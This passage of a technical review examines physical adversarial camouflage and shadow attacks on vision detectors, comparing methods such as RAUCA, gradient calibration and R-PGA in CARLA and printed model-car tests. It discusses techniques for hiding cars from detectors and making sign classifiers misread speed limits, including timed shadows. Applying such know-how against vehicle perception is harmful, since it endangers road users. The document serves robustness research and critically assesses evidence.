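The extended paper's test of printed camouflage covered sunlight, shadow and darkness, with 576 photographs of each car. The average over six detectors was 44.8 for the new camouflage, 47.7 for the conference version, 49.7 for ACTIVE and 92.4 for the plain model. The new camouflage led the conference version by about 3 points here, compared with almost 9 in unfamiliar CARLA weather, so part of its gain in simulation was evidently specific to the simulator.

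### A stronger camouflage with no lighting model

RAUCA's results suggest that a texture must be optimised under realistic lighting to remain effective when the weather changes. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, got better results in CARLA without such lighting. Their renderer looks up the texture's colour for each pixel of the car and pastes the car onto a CARLA background. Their equations have no terms for shading, fog or highlights on the car.

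They changed how the gradients update the texture. A distant car covers few pixels, so each training step changes only scattered points on the texture. Their "gradient calibration" copies each point's update to its neighbours within a set radius. A second procedure handles views whose gradients would change the texture in conflicting ways. It ranks the views in a batch by how well the detector still detects the car, then removes from each view's gradient any part that overlaps with the gradients of higher-ranked views.

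Liang and colleagues tested the result on YOLOv3 in five CARLA settings, along with the older camouflages.

| Camouflage | Noon | Sunset | Night | Foggy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 92.27 | 90.17 | 92.34 | 79.01 | 93.99 |
| DAS | 86.67 | 86.81 | 88.74 | 81.70 | 88.54 |
| FCA | 66.99 | 52.56 | 73.55 | 59.81 | 64.64 |
| DTA | 69.48 | 54.49 | 68.99 | 55.32 | 67.40 |
| ACTIVE | 50.28 | 32.18 | 38.40 | 26.87 | 43.30 |
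| RAUCA | 29.63 | 13.19 | 27.49 | 16.02 | 24.86 |
| Gradient calibration | 5.25 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 2.42 | 2.62 |

In Liang and colleagues' tests, every camouflaged car had a lower detection score in fog than at noon, and all except the DAS car had a lower score in rain. This goes against their claim that fog and rain weaken camouflages by obscuring their patterns. The plain car was easiest to detect in the "rainy" setting, so that setting can't have obscured much. The four best camouflages worked least well at noon. Liang and colleagues attribute this to overexposure, which turns the brightest colours white and would remove contrasts between them.

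Their ablation shows how well a texture can perform without a lighting model. With neither of the gradient procedures, the texture scored 11.75 on YOLOv3, slightly better than RAUCA's 13.19. With calibration alone, it scored 3.45. On Faster R-CNN, however, the texture with neither procedure scored 40.95 and RAUCA scored 23.34. RAUCA's more realistic training images may help against detectors that the designer did not target, or some other difference between the methods may explain the result.

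The weather scores also overstate how well the camouflages would work in driving. They appear to be averages over camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, because the sunset figures match the averages in the paper's viewing-angle test. A camera on a car views other cars from close to 0 degrees, where the uncovered tyres are in plain view. At 0 degrees, the gradient-calibration texture scored 12.53 and RAUCA 38.67. The new camouflage also did less well in photographs of a printed model than in CARLA.

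### What "rainy" means in CARLA

Liang and colleagues don't give the settings behind "rainy". CARLA has separate settings for precipitation, precipitation deposits (puddles) and wetness, so a scene can have puddles under a dry sky, or rain over a road without puddles. Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, a client library for the Rust programming language, also lists the three as separate entries in CARLA's presets.

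In CARLA's current Unreal Engine 5 code, precipitation fills a box around each colour camera with falling drops, up to 40 metres ahead, and adds a rain effect to the lens. Under heavy cloud, precipitation also darkens the sky without changing the light on the ground. These effects change the view of the car but not its surface. According to a comment in the code, a saved setting had stopped the rain from following the cameras, which is a good reason to check the images before trusting a weather label. Zhou and colleagues used the older Unreal Engine 4 version, which may draw rain differently.

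CARLA sets cloud cover separately from rain, and cloud may affect a camouflage more than rain does. In the current code, full cloud cover cuts direct sunlight from about 100,000 lux to 1,200. This removes most hard shadows and highlights and would also prevent overexposure. If Liang and colleagues' "rainy" setting included heavy cloud, that could explain why most camouflages worked better in it than at noon.

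The effect of the wetness setting on a car is less clear. According to CARLA's *AWeather Class Reference*, applying new weather updates the parameters and notifies a Blueprint, a script in Unreal's visual programming system. A surface looks wet only if its material uses the wetness value. CARLA's list of weather fields gives names and defaults but doesn't specify whether car paint uses this value. An experimenter could find out by comparing pictures of the same car with wetness at 0 and at 100, keeping every other field unchanged.

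In RAUCA's tests, Zhou and colleagues use fixed values for the sticker's finish and take only the base colour from the adversarial texture. A material built that way would keep its dry finish in any weather, so the "wet" presets probably tested a dry car on a wet street. No published test was found that changes only the wetness of the road, or only that of the texture.

### Water on a rough surface

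Real wraps do get wet, and the effect depends on their finish. Lekner and Dorf (1988), in *Why some things are darker when wet*, refined an explanation that Ångström had published in 1925. A dry, rough surface absorbs some of the light and scatters the rest away. Under a film of water, light that scatters at more than about 49 degrees from the vertical cannot leave the film. The top of the film reflects it back to the surface, which gets another chance to absorb it. Adding up all the round trips gives the share of light absorbed:

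$$A = \frac{(1-R)\,a}{1-p\,(1-a)}$$

Here $R$ is the share of incoming light that the top of the film reflects, about 2% for light arriving face-on, and $a$ is the share that the surface absorbs at each contact. The film reflects a share $p$ of the scattered light back to the surface, which Lekner and Dorf calculate as 0.475 for water. Water also raises $a$ a little, because light passes into most materials more easily from water than from air. In Ångström's measurements, wetting lowered the albedo of sand from 0.182 to 0.091.

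The formula applies to the two blocks used earlier, with albedos of 0.05 and 0.8, if they are printed on a rough, perfectly matt sheet. The calculation uses a refractive index of 2 for the material, as Lekner and Dorf do in their comparison with experiment. Seen face-on under a uniform sky, the wet bright block drops to 0.67 and the dark one to 0.044, including the film's own reflection, so the contrast falls only from 16 to 15. At 80 degrees the film reflects about 35% of the light from the sky and the contrast falls to 2.1, whereas the dry sheet would keep its contrast of 16 at every angle.

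Without the film's reflection, the bright block loses about a fifth of its brightness and the dark block loses half. RAUCA's extractor could only approximate this, since it applies the same multiplier and the same addition to every texture colour.

A glossy wrap should change much less. Physics Van's *Why are wet Things Darker?* (2012) reports an informal experiment in which water barely altered glossy white paint on a window sill but darkened a light blue shirt a lot. The pigment in glossy paint already lies under a smooth, clear layer that traps light as a film of water would. A matt wrap can change more because water fills the tiny hollows in its surface and makes it shiny. Even a thin film of water reflects 2% of the light that hits it face-on, compared with 0.8% for RAUCA's simulated sticker.

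A researcher could prepare a wet version of a texture before loading it into CARLA. *Determining Wet Surfaces from Dry* demonstrates the colour change by applying Lekner and Dorf's model to parts of photographs. The researcher would also need to adjust the material's roughness and specular value, because darkening the colours does not add shine.

### Reflections in a wet road

Lekner and Dorf expect their explanation to apply best to rough solids such as asphalt, so a wet road becomes darker. It also reflects like a mirror at low angles, because water fills the gaps between the stones and forms a smooth top. If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a bumper half a metre high is 15 metres ahead, the bumper's reflection reaches the camera at about 83 degrees from the vertical, where the full Fresnel equations give water a reflectance of 46%. The lower part of the car, including its camouflage,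 appears upside down beneath the car at almost half its brightness, although ripples and protruding stones blur the image.

At night, a wet road reflects much of the light from a driver's own headlights forward instead of back to the camera, so the road looks darker and some of the light strikes the car in front from below. Oncoming headlights also produce long streaks on the road, which may run beside or across the reflection of a camouflaged car.

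Adding wet streets to RAUCA's 16 training conditions would not be enough to reproduce these reflections. The background comes from a picture of the plain car, so a puddle next to the camouflaged car would still reflect the plain one. The renderer would have to redraw the reflection each time the texture changed.

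## Cast shadows and the position of the sun

A cast shadow can make a vision model fail on an object that has no adversarial texture. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a US speed limit sign and filmed the sign while moving towards it. A classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 96% of them it read 25 as 35. The classifier did not have to find the sign, as a detector would, because Zhong and colleagues themselves drew a box around it in every frame.

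### Modelling and placing the shadow

To choose the shadow's shape, Zhong and colleagues first simulate it on a digital image. The shadow is a triangle, clipped to the outline of the sign. Inside the triangle, the program converts the image to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A and B), and multiplies the lightness by a coefficient $k$:

$$(L, A, B) \rightarrow (kL,\ A,\ B)$$

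A lower $k$ means a darker shadow. In 400 photographs from a collection of shadow images, lightness in shadow averaged 0.43 times the lightness outside it, while the ratios for the colour channels A and B were 0.99 and 0.90. Zhong and colleagues therefore did not change either colour channel, although outdoor shadows tend to be slightly blue because skylight illuminates them.

The model also departs from physics in that a single $k$ doesn't dim all colours equally, because lightness follows only roughly the cube root of the reflected light. By the standard formula, a $k$ of 0.43 leaves 14% of the light on a bright area (lightness 80 out of 100) but 25% on a dark one (lightness 30). The contrast between them falls from 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1, whereas a real shadow over both areas wouldn't change it. The digital results may therefore slightly overstate the effect of a real shadow.

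The search has to find six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit images and read the classifier's confidence scores but can't look inside the network. They tried to estimate gradients from those scores, but the estimates exploded or vanished, probably because a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. So they used particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidate triangles. In each round, every candidate moves towards the best position it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The best triangle is the one that results in the lowest confidence in the correct class, and the search stops once the classifier misclassifies the image. If a search fails, the program starts again with new triangles, up to five times in all.

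For shadows on real signs, they average the score over the original image and ten altered copies that vary in perspective, brightness, blur and $k$. This is expectation over transformation, applied to a shadow instead of a texture.

### How dark the shadow has to be

Zhong and colleagues tested two classifiers, one trained on American signs (LISA) and one on German signs (GTSRB). Both were already dated in 2022. Their architectures came from Eykholt and co-authors' 2018 study of stickers on road signs, and the two sets of sign photographs date from 2012. Without shadows, the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for shadows of different darkness. The second row converts $k$ into light with the standard lightness formula.

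| Coefficient $k$ | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light left on a bright area (%) | 4 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Success on American signs | 100.00 | 98.23 | 96.04 | 88.81 | 72.71 |
| Success on German signs | 97.37 | 90.47 | 87.15 | 80.36 | 66.73 |

Even a faint shadow that left 42% of the light caused errors on about two thirds of the German signs. But these are worst cases, because the search fitted a new triangle to each photograph. Fainter shadows also needed more careful placement. On American signs, a successful search took an average of 27 queries at a $k$ of 0.20 and 293 at 0.70. Zhong and colleagues do not report a success rate for randomly placed triangles, which would indicate how often the shadow of an ordinary branch or lamp post might cause the same error.

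Retraining the classifiers on images with random triangular shadows reduced the attack's success at a $k$ of 0.43 from 98% to 59% on American signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Some of the weakness therefore came from having too few shadows in the training data, and a newer classifier might not have that problem.

The attack needs a single strong light source. In a dark stairwell, a torch worked as well as the sun, and the classifier misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. When there are several lamps, each one lights the shadows cast by the others. The digital version also needs an outline of the sign in every picture. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to Street View photographs of real signs and notes that the outline changes with the camera's angle.

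### Shadows on a printed patch

The signs in these experiments had no adversarial texture. A shadow across such a texture could break up the contrasts that fool the detector, or add an edge that causes more detection errors. We found no published test, including in work from 2025 and 2026, in which a shadow edge moves across an adversarial texture while everything else stays the same.

In the closest experiment, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches of about 119 by 84 centimetres, put them on car roofs and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building. They report the detector's average confidence that a patched car is an object, divided by its average confidence without the patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

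| Car | Parked in sun | Parked in shade | Moving, sun and shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 |

Shade made no difference to the patch on the grey car, which is expected if shade dims the whole patch evenly. On the white car, the patch worked better in shade, possibly because of overexposure in direct sun. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that a printed patch loses its effect in overexposed images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a printed patch became less effective as the light increased over five levels. Both papers varied the overall light, without a shadow edge.

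The moving cars were in both sun and shade, so shadow edges presumably crossed the patches in some frames. The patches still lowered the detector's confidence by about two thirds or more on average, but that average doesn't separate out the frames with shadow edges, and the motion itself may have affected the result.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, print the same sun and shade figures and credit them to an earlier publication, so they add no new evidence. Their simulated lighting brightens or darkens the whole picture by a random factor. Optimising a roof patch with this lighting and simulated rain, snow and fog had mixed results. The patch lowered the detector's confidence by 54%, compared with 73% for a patch optimised without these effects, but the detector's average precision was also slightly lower, at 4.1% instead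 of 6.0%, which indicates a stronger patch.

Light can change a texture's effect on a detector, at least when the texture is designed for it. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) optimised a patch for a stop sign that has little effect in ordinary light but makes a detector miss the sign when a green lamp shines on it. In digital tests, YOLOv3 recognised the patched signs correctly without coloured light, and the hiding attack succeeded 95.6% of the time with it. The lamp lights the whole patch and changes its colour, whereas a shadow changes the brightness of one part. The same optimisation could in principle produce a patch that a shadow activates.

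A direct test would need a plain car, a car with a random pattern and a car with the adversarial texture, each with and without the same shadow. The plain car is needed because a shadow can cause errors by itself, so any extra errors on the textured car in shadow might have nothing to do with the texture.

### Renderers that shade and renderers that cast shadows

For a matt surface in sunlight, the rendering equation becomes

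$$L_o = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left[\,V\,E_{\text{sun}}\,\max(0,\ n\cdot\omega_s) + E_{\text{sky}}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the albedo, $E_{\text{sun}}$ the strength of the sunlight, $\omega_s$ the direction of the sun and $E_{\text{sky}}$ the light from the sky and nearby objects. The visibility $V$ is 1 if the sun can reach the point and 0 if something blocks it.

Shading is the cosine term, which needs only the direction the surface faces, so any simple renderer can make the side of a car facing away from the sun darker than the side facing it. To calculate $V$, the renderer has to check whether a tree, another vehicle or the car's own mirror blocks the sun. Without that check, no shadow edges will cross the car's texture, even though its shading may look convincing.

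| Renderer | Shadows on the texture |
|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer (DAS, FCA) | Shading only |
| PyTorch3D (FPA, PAV-Camou) | Shading only with the built-in shaders |
| Networks trained on CARLA images (ACTIVE, RAUCA) | Can copy shadows from the picture of the plain car |
| Mitsuba | Casts shadows from any object in the 3D scene |
| Unreal Engine and CARLA | Cast shadows from scene objects that have shadows switched on |

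Liu and colleagues explain that differentiable renderers give up much of the physics of light to obtain gradients. They can still include cast shadows when only the texture changes, because repainting a car door doesn't change where a tree's shadow falls. $V$ therefore stays fixed and scales the gradient at each point. A researcher could calculate the shadows once for each scene and sun position, then reuse them throughout the optimisation. PAV-Camou pastes a PyTorch3D pattern into CARLA's picture, so a tree's shadow would darken the windows and the plain bodywork but stop at the edge of the pattern.

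A real photograph may already contain a shadow of the right shape and colour, but the pipeline that Fang and colleagues use to edit photographs doesn't explicitly model 3D geometry, so it can't work out where that shadow would fall an hour later.

The sharpness of a shadow's edge also matters. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs the edge by roughly 9 millimetres for every metre between the object and the surface. Cardboard a metre from a sign casts a shadow with an almost sharp edge, so a hard-edged triangle models it well. The same triangle is a poor model of the shadow of a branch 20 metres away, because that shadow's edge is nearly 19 centimetres wide and covers a large part of a road sign.

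### Where the sun can stand

CARLA lets the user set the sun's altitude and azimuth (its compass direction) independently. Outdoors, latitude, date and hour fix both. The altitude $h$ follows from

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

where $\varphi$ is the latitude and $H$ the hour angle, which is zero at solar noon and changes by 15 degrees an hour. The declination $\delta$ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. On day $n$ of the year it is approximately

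$$\delta = 23.44^\circ\,\sin\!\left(360^\circ\,\frac{n+284}{365}\right)$$

The azimuth $A$, measured clockwise from north, follows from

$$\cos A = \frac{\sin\delta - \sin\varphi\,\sin h}{\cos\varphi\,\cos h}$$

in the morning, and is 360 degrees minus that angle in the afternoon.

At noon the first formula simplifies to $h = 90^\circ - \varphi + \delta$ for places north of the tropics. At 52 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Berlin and Warsaw, this gives 61 degrees at midsummer and 15 degrees at midwinter.

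| At 52° north | 21 June | Equinox | 21 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude at noon | 61° | 38° | 15° |
| Altitude three hours later | 45° | 26° | 5° |
| Noon shadow of a 10-metre tree | 5.5 m | 13 m | 39 m |
| Noon sunlight on a level bonnet | 88% | 62% | 25% |
| Noon sunlight on a door facing the sun | 48% | 79% | 97% |

The last two rows give the share of the direct beam that reaches the surface, compared with a surface that faces the sun squarely.

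The highest sun in RAUCA's training images is directly overhead, at 90 degrees, which occurs only in the tropics. CARLA's default of 75 degrees occurs only within about 38 degrees of the equator. An overhead sun gives a vertical door or sign no direct light, so the pattern on it is lit only by the sky and by light from the ground. The sun's compass direction is also limited. At 52 degrees north, the sun is never within about 50 degrees of due north while it is above the horizon.

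Sun positions that are impossible at the simulated location don't necessarily harm a texture, but they use up training images that could have shown a low winter sun. To represent a particular city, a researcher could draw random dates and hours, calculate the sun's altitude and azimuth there for each one, and discard those when the sun is below the horizon.

Zhong and colleagues simulated a timed attack using the sun's real path. They placed a board one metre in front of a south-facing sign at 45 degrees north and shaped it so that its shadow would make a classifier misread the sign at 8:30 in the morning. The classifier misread all eight German speed limit signs around that time, for between dozens of seconds and several minutes each. It misread a 30 sign from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52, first as 80 and then as 20. At an equinox, the shadow would move about 17 millimetres a minute across the sign,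 so it would have moved less than 5 centimetres during that error. A test at a single sun position could easily miss such an effect.

### Long shadows and glancing reflections

When the sun is low, more objects can cast shadows on a camouflaged car. With the sun at 5 degrees above the horizon, a van 2 metres high casts a shadow 23 metres long, which can cross a car in the next lane. The shadow removes most of the light from a door that faces the sun, but it may be faint on the bonnet, because a level surface receives little direct sunlight at that angle.

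Low sun also changes the reflections. A level bonnet reflects sunlight upwards at the same angle at which it arrives. The camera in the earlier bonnet example looked down at about 6 degrees, so when the sun is about that low on a December afternoon at 52 degrees north, a driver heading towards it would see its reflection in the bonnet of the car facing them. By Schlick's approximation, a glossy surface reflects about 60% of the light at that angle, compared with 4% face-on. The pattern receives less than a tenth of the direct beam, so the highlight is strongest when the colours around it are dim. The sun's reflection in a smooth bonnet is small, but curves and roughness stretch it into a streak. When the sun is overhead, a level bonnet reflects the light straight back up, away from any camera on the road.

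## Printed camouflage on a model car under three levels of light

In March 2026, a research team stuck six printed camouflages in turn on a model car and photographed it in strong, normal and low light, much as the weather tests in CARLA had changed the light on a simulated car. YOLOv3 detected the plain car equally well at all three levels. But all six camouflages worked less well in low light than in normal light, and five also worked less well in strong light. One camouflage whose effectiveness had hardly varied across CARLA's weather settings almost stopped working in low light.

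The team's own method, R-PGA, did best at every light level. It reconstructs a car from photographs and separates the paint's colour from the light that fell on it, so the optimiser can change only the paint.

### A car rebuilt from photographs

R-PGA extends an earlier method called PGA. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, present PGA as the first physical attack based on 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a large cloud of fuzzy ellipsoids, the Gaussians, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. To draw a pixel, the program blends the ellipsoids along the line of sight from front to back:

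$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th ellipsoid and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. The program adjusts all the ellipsoids until the drawn images match the photographs, so nobody has to build a 3D model of the car by hand. PGA uses 200 to 300 photographs per object, according to its supplementary material, and these can come from a short video.

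The colour of an ellipsoid can change with the direction $\omega$ from which the camera sees it:

$$c(\omega) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell} k_{\ell m}\,Y_{\ell m}(\omega)$$

The spherical harmonics $Y_{\ell m}$ are fixed patterns on a sphere that become finer as $\ell$ increases. The fit determines their weights $k_{\ell m}$. The term with $\ell = 0$ is the same in every direction, and the higher terms add the differences between views.

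Ordinary Gaussian splatting has no separate variables for paint and light, so the fit stores both in each ellipsoid's colour weights. If a red bonnet has a white highlight visible only from the front, the ellipsoids there become white from the front and red from the side. The fit records a shadow under the sill as dark paint. The result reproduces the photographs well, but its colours include the lighting in those photographs.

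This causes trouble when an optimiser repaints the car. If it can change all the weights, it can give the same spot one colour for a camera on the left and another for a camera behind, which a printed sheet cannot do. Lou and colleagues also found ellipsoids inside the bodywork that were hidden from one viewpoint and visible from another. They added terms to the fit that pull the ellipsoids onto the surface, and let the attack change only the weight with $\ell = 0$.

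Before each change to the camouflage, PGA also adds faint noise to the background. The noise helps the detector find the car, so that the pattern can't depend on one particular street. In CARLA, the complete method brought the average score over four detectors to 22.9, compared with 27.3 and 30.5 for versions without the full set of techniques. (Scores in this section are AP@0.5 in per cent.)

The fix for viewpoint does not remove the effect of lighting, because the weight that PGA optimises still combines the paint's reflectance with the light falling on it. Suppose the lower part of a door receives a fifth of the light that reaches the roof, and the optimiser gives it a target brightness of 0.16. The ink would need an albedo of 0.8. If it is printed with an albedo of 0.16 instead, the door will have a brightness of only 0.032. The highlights captured in the photographs also stay in place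 when the sun moves.

PGA nevertheless worked on real objects. Lou and colleagues filmed a Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan with a drone, made a camouflage from 282 frames and stuck it on the car. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 88.5 to 25.7. The full-size car makes this valuable evidence, but they report no comparison of different kinds of light. In their CARLA tests, PGA's average over the four detectors was 21.6 in sunny weather and 24.1 in cloudy weather. Baked lighting evidently did little harm over that modest change.

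They also printed PGA for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. Faster R-CNN, the detector they had attacked, scored 20.9 at 50 centimetres and 21.8 at a metre, compared with below 8 at every distance in CARLA. The average over all four detectors was about 28 for PGA at both distances and about 37 for RAUCA.

### Separating the paint from the light

R-PGA replaces the direction-dependent colour with four material properties for each ellipsoid: albedo, roughness, metallic value and surface normal. It computes the colour from these properties and the incoming light, using the rendering equation from the first section. After the fit, the attack changes only each ellipsoid's albedo, which is the same for all viewpoints and kinds of light.

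The team based its normals and lighting on *GIR* (2023), a method that uses Gaussians to estimate materials and light from photographs. A Gaussian ellipsoid on a surface tends to be flat, with its shortest axis pointing straight out of the surface. The program uses that axis as the normal.

Direct light comes from an environment map, a panoramic image that surrounds the car. Each pixel of the map gives the brightness of the light arriving from that direction. For the diffuse part of the reflection, the colour of a point is

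$$L = \frac{a}{\pi}\int_{\Omega} E(\omega_i)\,(n\cdot\omega_i)\,d\omega_i$$

where $a$ is the albedo, $E$ the map and $n$ the normal. Exchanging the map relights the car without touching the paint. A map for a clear noon has a tiny, extremely bright sun in a blue sky, whereas an overcast map is almost even.

The resolution of the environment map affects how glossy a surface looks. In a map 64 pixels wide, each pixel spans 5.6 degrees, so even a one-pixel sun would cover more than a hundred times its real area in the sky. Its reflection in a polished door would be a broad sheen instead of a sharp highlight. *GIR* compresses its environment maps so that it can learn them at high resolution.

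An environment map also treats all light as coming from very far away, so every point on the car receives the same light from a given direction unless another part of the car blocks it. The map therefore cannot reproduce the shadow of a nearby tree falling across half a door. R-PGA can train on different brightnesses, colours and directions of light, but not on the moving shadow edges discussed in the previous section.

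Separating paint from light is hard because different combinations can look the same. A grey door with an albedo of 0.4 under a light of brightness 1 looks the same as a pale door with an albedo of 0.8 under half the light. Highlights and differently angled panels help, but photographs taken in a single kind of light may still fit several combinations of paint and light. *ReCap* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of the same object in more than one environment. It compared five methods of relighting Gaussians under lighting maps not used in training, and its own method gave the most accurate pictures. *GIR* describes one earlier method that works well on metallic objects but less well on others, and another with the opposite strength. A polished car with matt stickers needs a method that works well on both kinds of surface.

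An error in the original albedo barely affects an attack, because the optimiser overwrites it. An error in the roughness or metallic value remains, because the attack doesn't change those properties. Leaving them unchanged could even be an advantage in R-PGA, which marks the camouflage area with plain coloured stickers before photographing the object. If the stickers have the same finish as the final print, the reconstruction can learn the right gloss from the photographs. RAUCA had to choose a value, and used a surface much duller than ordinary plastic.

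The team first tried to separate materials and light in the whole scene, but the reconstruction failed because too few photographs showed the outer parts of the street. They now reconstruct only the car. A second network repaints the photographed background to match the new lighting, and the program pastes the car into it. They trained this network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images with 18 vehicle models in five kinds of weather. So even a camouflage made from real photographs depends on CARLA for how a street looks at dusk, and the network only estimates any shadow under the car.

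### Sampling the hardest conditions

Expectation over transformation normally samples every condition with equal probability. R-PGA plotted where three camouflages made this way had failed, and found that the failures clustered at similar viewing angles. It attributes this to the car's shape and to the parts that the camouflage leaves uncovered. It therefore trains more on conditions in which the detector keeps finding the car.

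It divides the possible distances, angles and environment maps into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After training on bin $i$, the program averages the old score with the current loss $\ell_i$, which is the detector's confidence in the car:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\,s_i + 0.5\,\ell_i$$

The chance of drawing bin $i$ next is proportional to $e^{s_i}$. All scores start at 10, so the program is thousands of times more likely to draw a new bin than one it has already used four or five times. It therefore covers the full range of conditions early. Later, if the loss is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the program is only at most 2.7 times as likely to draw the hardest bin as the easiest.

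The team proves that this sampling amounts to minimising a smooth function that is never lower than the worst loss in any bin. However, the proof uses current losses, whereas the program uses running averages. With 1,000 bins, the function can also exceed the worst loss by up to 6.9, although a single confidence can't exceed 1. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for the worst condition, and the case for the sampling depends on experiments.

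In those experiments, the team removed one part of R-PGA at a time and tested the results in CARLA. They optimised the camouflage against YOLOv3 and also tested it on five other detectors.

| Version of R-PGA | YOLOv3 | Average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Without sampling of hard conditions | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Without the repainted background | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Without separation of material and light | 8.2 | 12.6 |

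Separating material from light made the largest difference, almost 6 points. Part of that gain may come from preventing the optimiser from giving one spot different colours from different sides, which would help even under a constant sun. The scores combine six weather settings, so they don't show whether the gain was larger in unusual light.

### The printed test

For the physical test, the team printed the camouflages as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs per camouflage from all around the car, with the camera angled down at 30 or 60 degrees from 20 to 50 centimetres away. YOLOv3 was the only detector. The table compares its scores on these photographs with its scores in the team's CARLA test, which used 4,320 images per camouflage. The plain car scored much lower in CARLA partly because that test included views from directly overhead.

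| Camouflage | CARLA | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 52.5 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 28.4 |
| Extended RAUCA | 11.2 | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| GRAC | 15.2 | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 | 62.7 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
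| DTA | 34.6 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 83.3 |

GRAC is closely related to the gradient-calibration camouflage. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed GRAC in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* to handle conflicts between the texture changes that different viewing angles require.

The gradient-calibration camouflage gives the clearest result. In normal light it was nearly as good as the extended RAUCA, but in low light YOLOv3's score rose by 58 points, to within about 10 points of its score for the plain car. In the CARLA weather test described earlier, the same method had scored between 1.9 and 5.3, with its lowest score at night. Something about the light on the model, or the camera's response to it, weakened the pattern. A poor print or a badly fitted sticker would have spoiled the photographs in normal light as well, and a general problem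 with detection in low light would have lowered the plain car's score, which stayed at about 91.

In normal light, the ranking was almost the same as in CARLA. R-PGA, the extended RAUCA and gradient calibration came first, second and third in both tests, DTA came last, and only GRAC and ACTIVE changed places. In strong and low light, however, ACTIVE moved up to second place, ahead of three methods that had beaten it in CARLA. A CARLA ranking that holds in normal light may therefore not hold in strong or low light.

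R-PGA had the lowest score at each light level, but it was no steadier than ACTIVE. Its score rose by 18 points from normal to low light, and ACTIVE's rose by 15. The team names the extended RAUCA as the strongest competitor and gives R-PGA's lead as 6 points. But ACTIVE had a better average than the extended RAUCA, so R-PGA's lead over the runner-up was about 4 points. If the scores behave roughly like shares of 1,200 photographs, chance could produce a gap of nearly that size between two equally good camouflages. For a single light level, with about 400 photographs, chance could produce a gap of 6 or 7 points.

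The printed test did not include PGA. Comparing a print of PGA with one of R-PGA would have tested whether separating paint from light helps on a real surface. The evidence for that separation comes only from CARLA.

### Darkness or camera noise

The team calls the three levels strong, normal and low, but gives no light readings or camera settings. This makes the low-light result hard to interpret, because dim light makes images noisier and changes how the camera processes them. The random variation between shots is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and about 10% for one that collects 100. The camera then amplifies both signal and noise, and often smooths the picture to hide the grain. Either step can obscure the small colour differences in a camouflage while the car's outline, wheels and windows stay easy to recognise. This would fit the scores well, but nobody has tested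 it on these prints. One test would be to photograph the model in normal light with a very short exposure and high amplification. If the gradient-calibration camouflage failed there too, the cause would be the camera and not the lighting.

In the RAUCA team's printed test, by contrast, all four camouflages had lower scores at night than at noon, but so did the plain car, so the detector itself worked less well in that darkness. Two tests described as "low light" or "night" can thus produce opposite effects, and comparing them would require light readings and exposure times.

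Strong light raised the scores of five camouflages and weakened gradient calibration the most. Its designers had already noticed that it worked worst at noon in CARLA and suspected overexposure. On the model car, a glossy sticker could also have reflected the lamp's light.

### From a model car to a road

The distances of 20 to 50 centimetres are reasonable for a 1:24 model, since they correspond to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. The printing and lighting scale less well. A printed dot a tenth of a millimetre wide would be 2.4 millimetres wide on a full-size car. A lamp a metre from the model, unlike the sun, lights one end noticeably more strongly than the other.

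The camera angles matter more for gloss. Even at 30 degrees, the camera looks down on the roof and bonnet much more steeply than a camera in a following or oncoming car would, so it misses the strong reflections at grazing angles. Low angles are also difficult for reasons other than gloss. Liang and colleagues photographed their own printed camouflage from three heights, and it worked least well from the lowest, as it had in CARLA. The 30- and 60-degree photographs therefore probably overstate how well every camouflage in the R-PGA test works.

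The team had optimised R-PGA against YOLOv3, an old detector, and it was much less effective against newer ones in CARLA. It lowered the score from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP, which was trained to find objects from text descriptions, and from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO, a detector based on transformers. There are no results with printed camouflage for either detector, but DINO kept more than four fifths of its score in simulation, so the pattern is unlikely to hide a car from it on the road.

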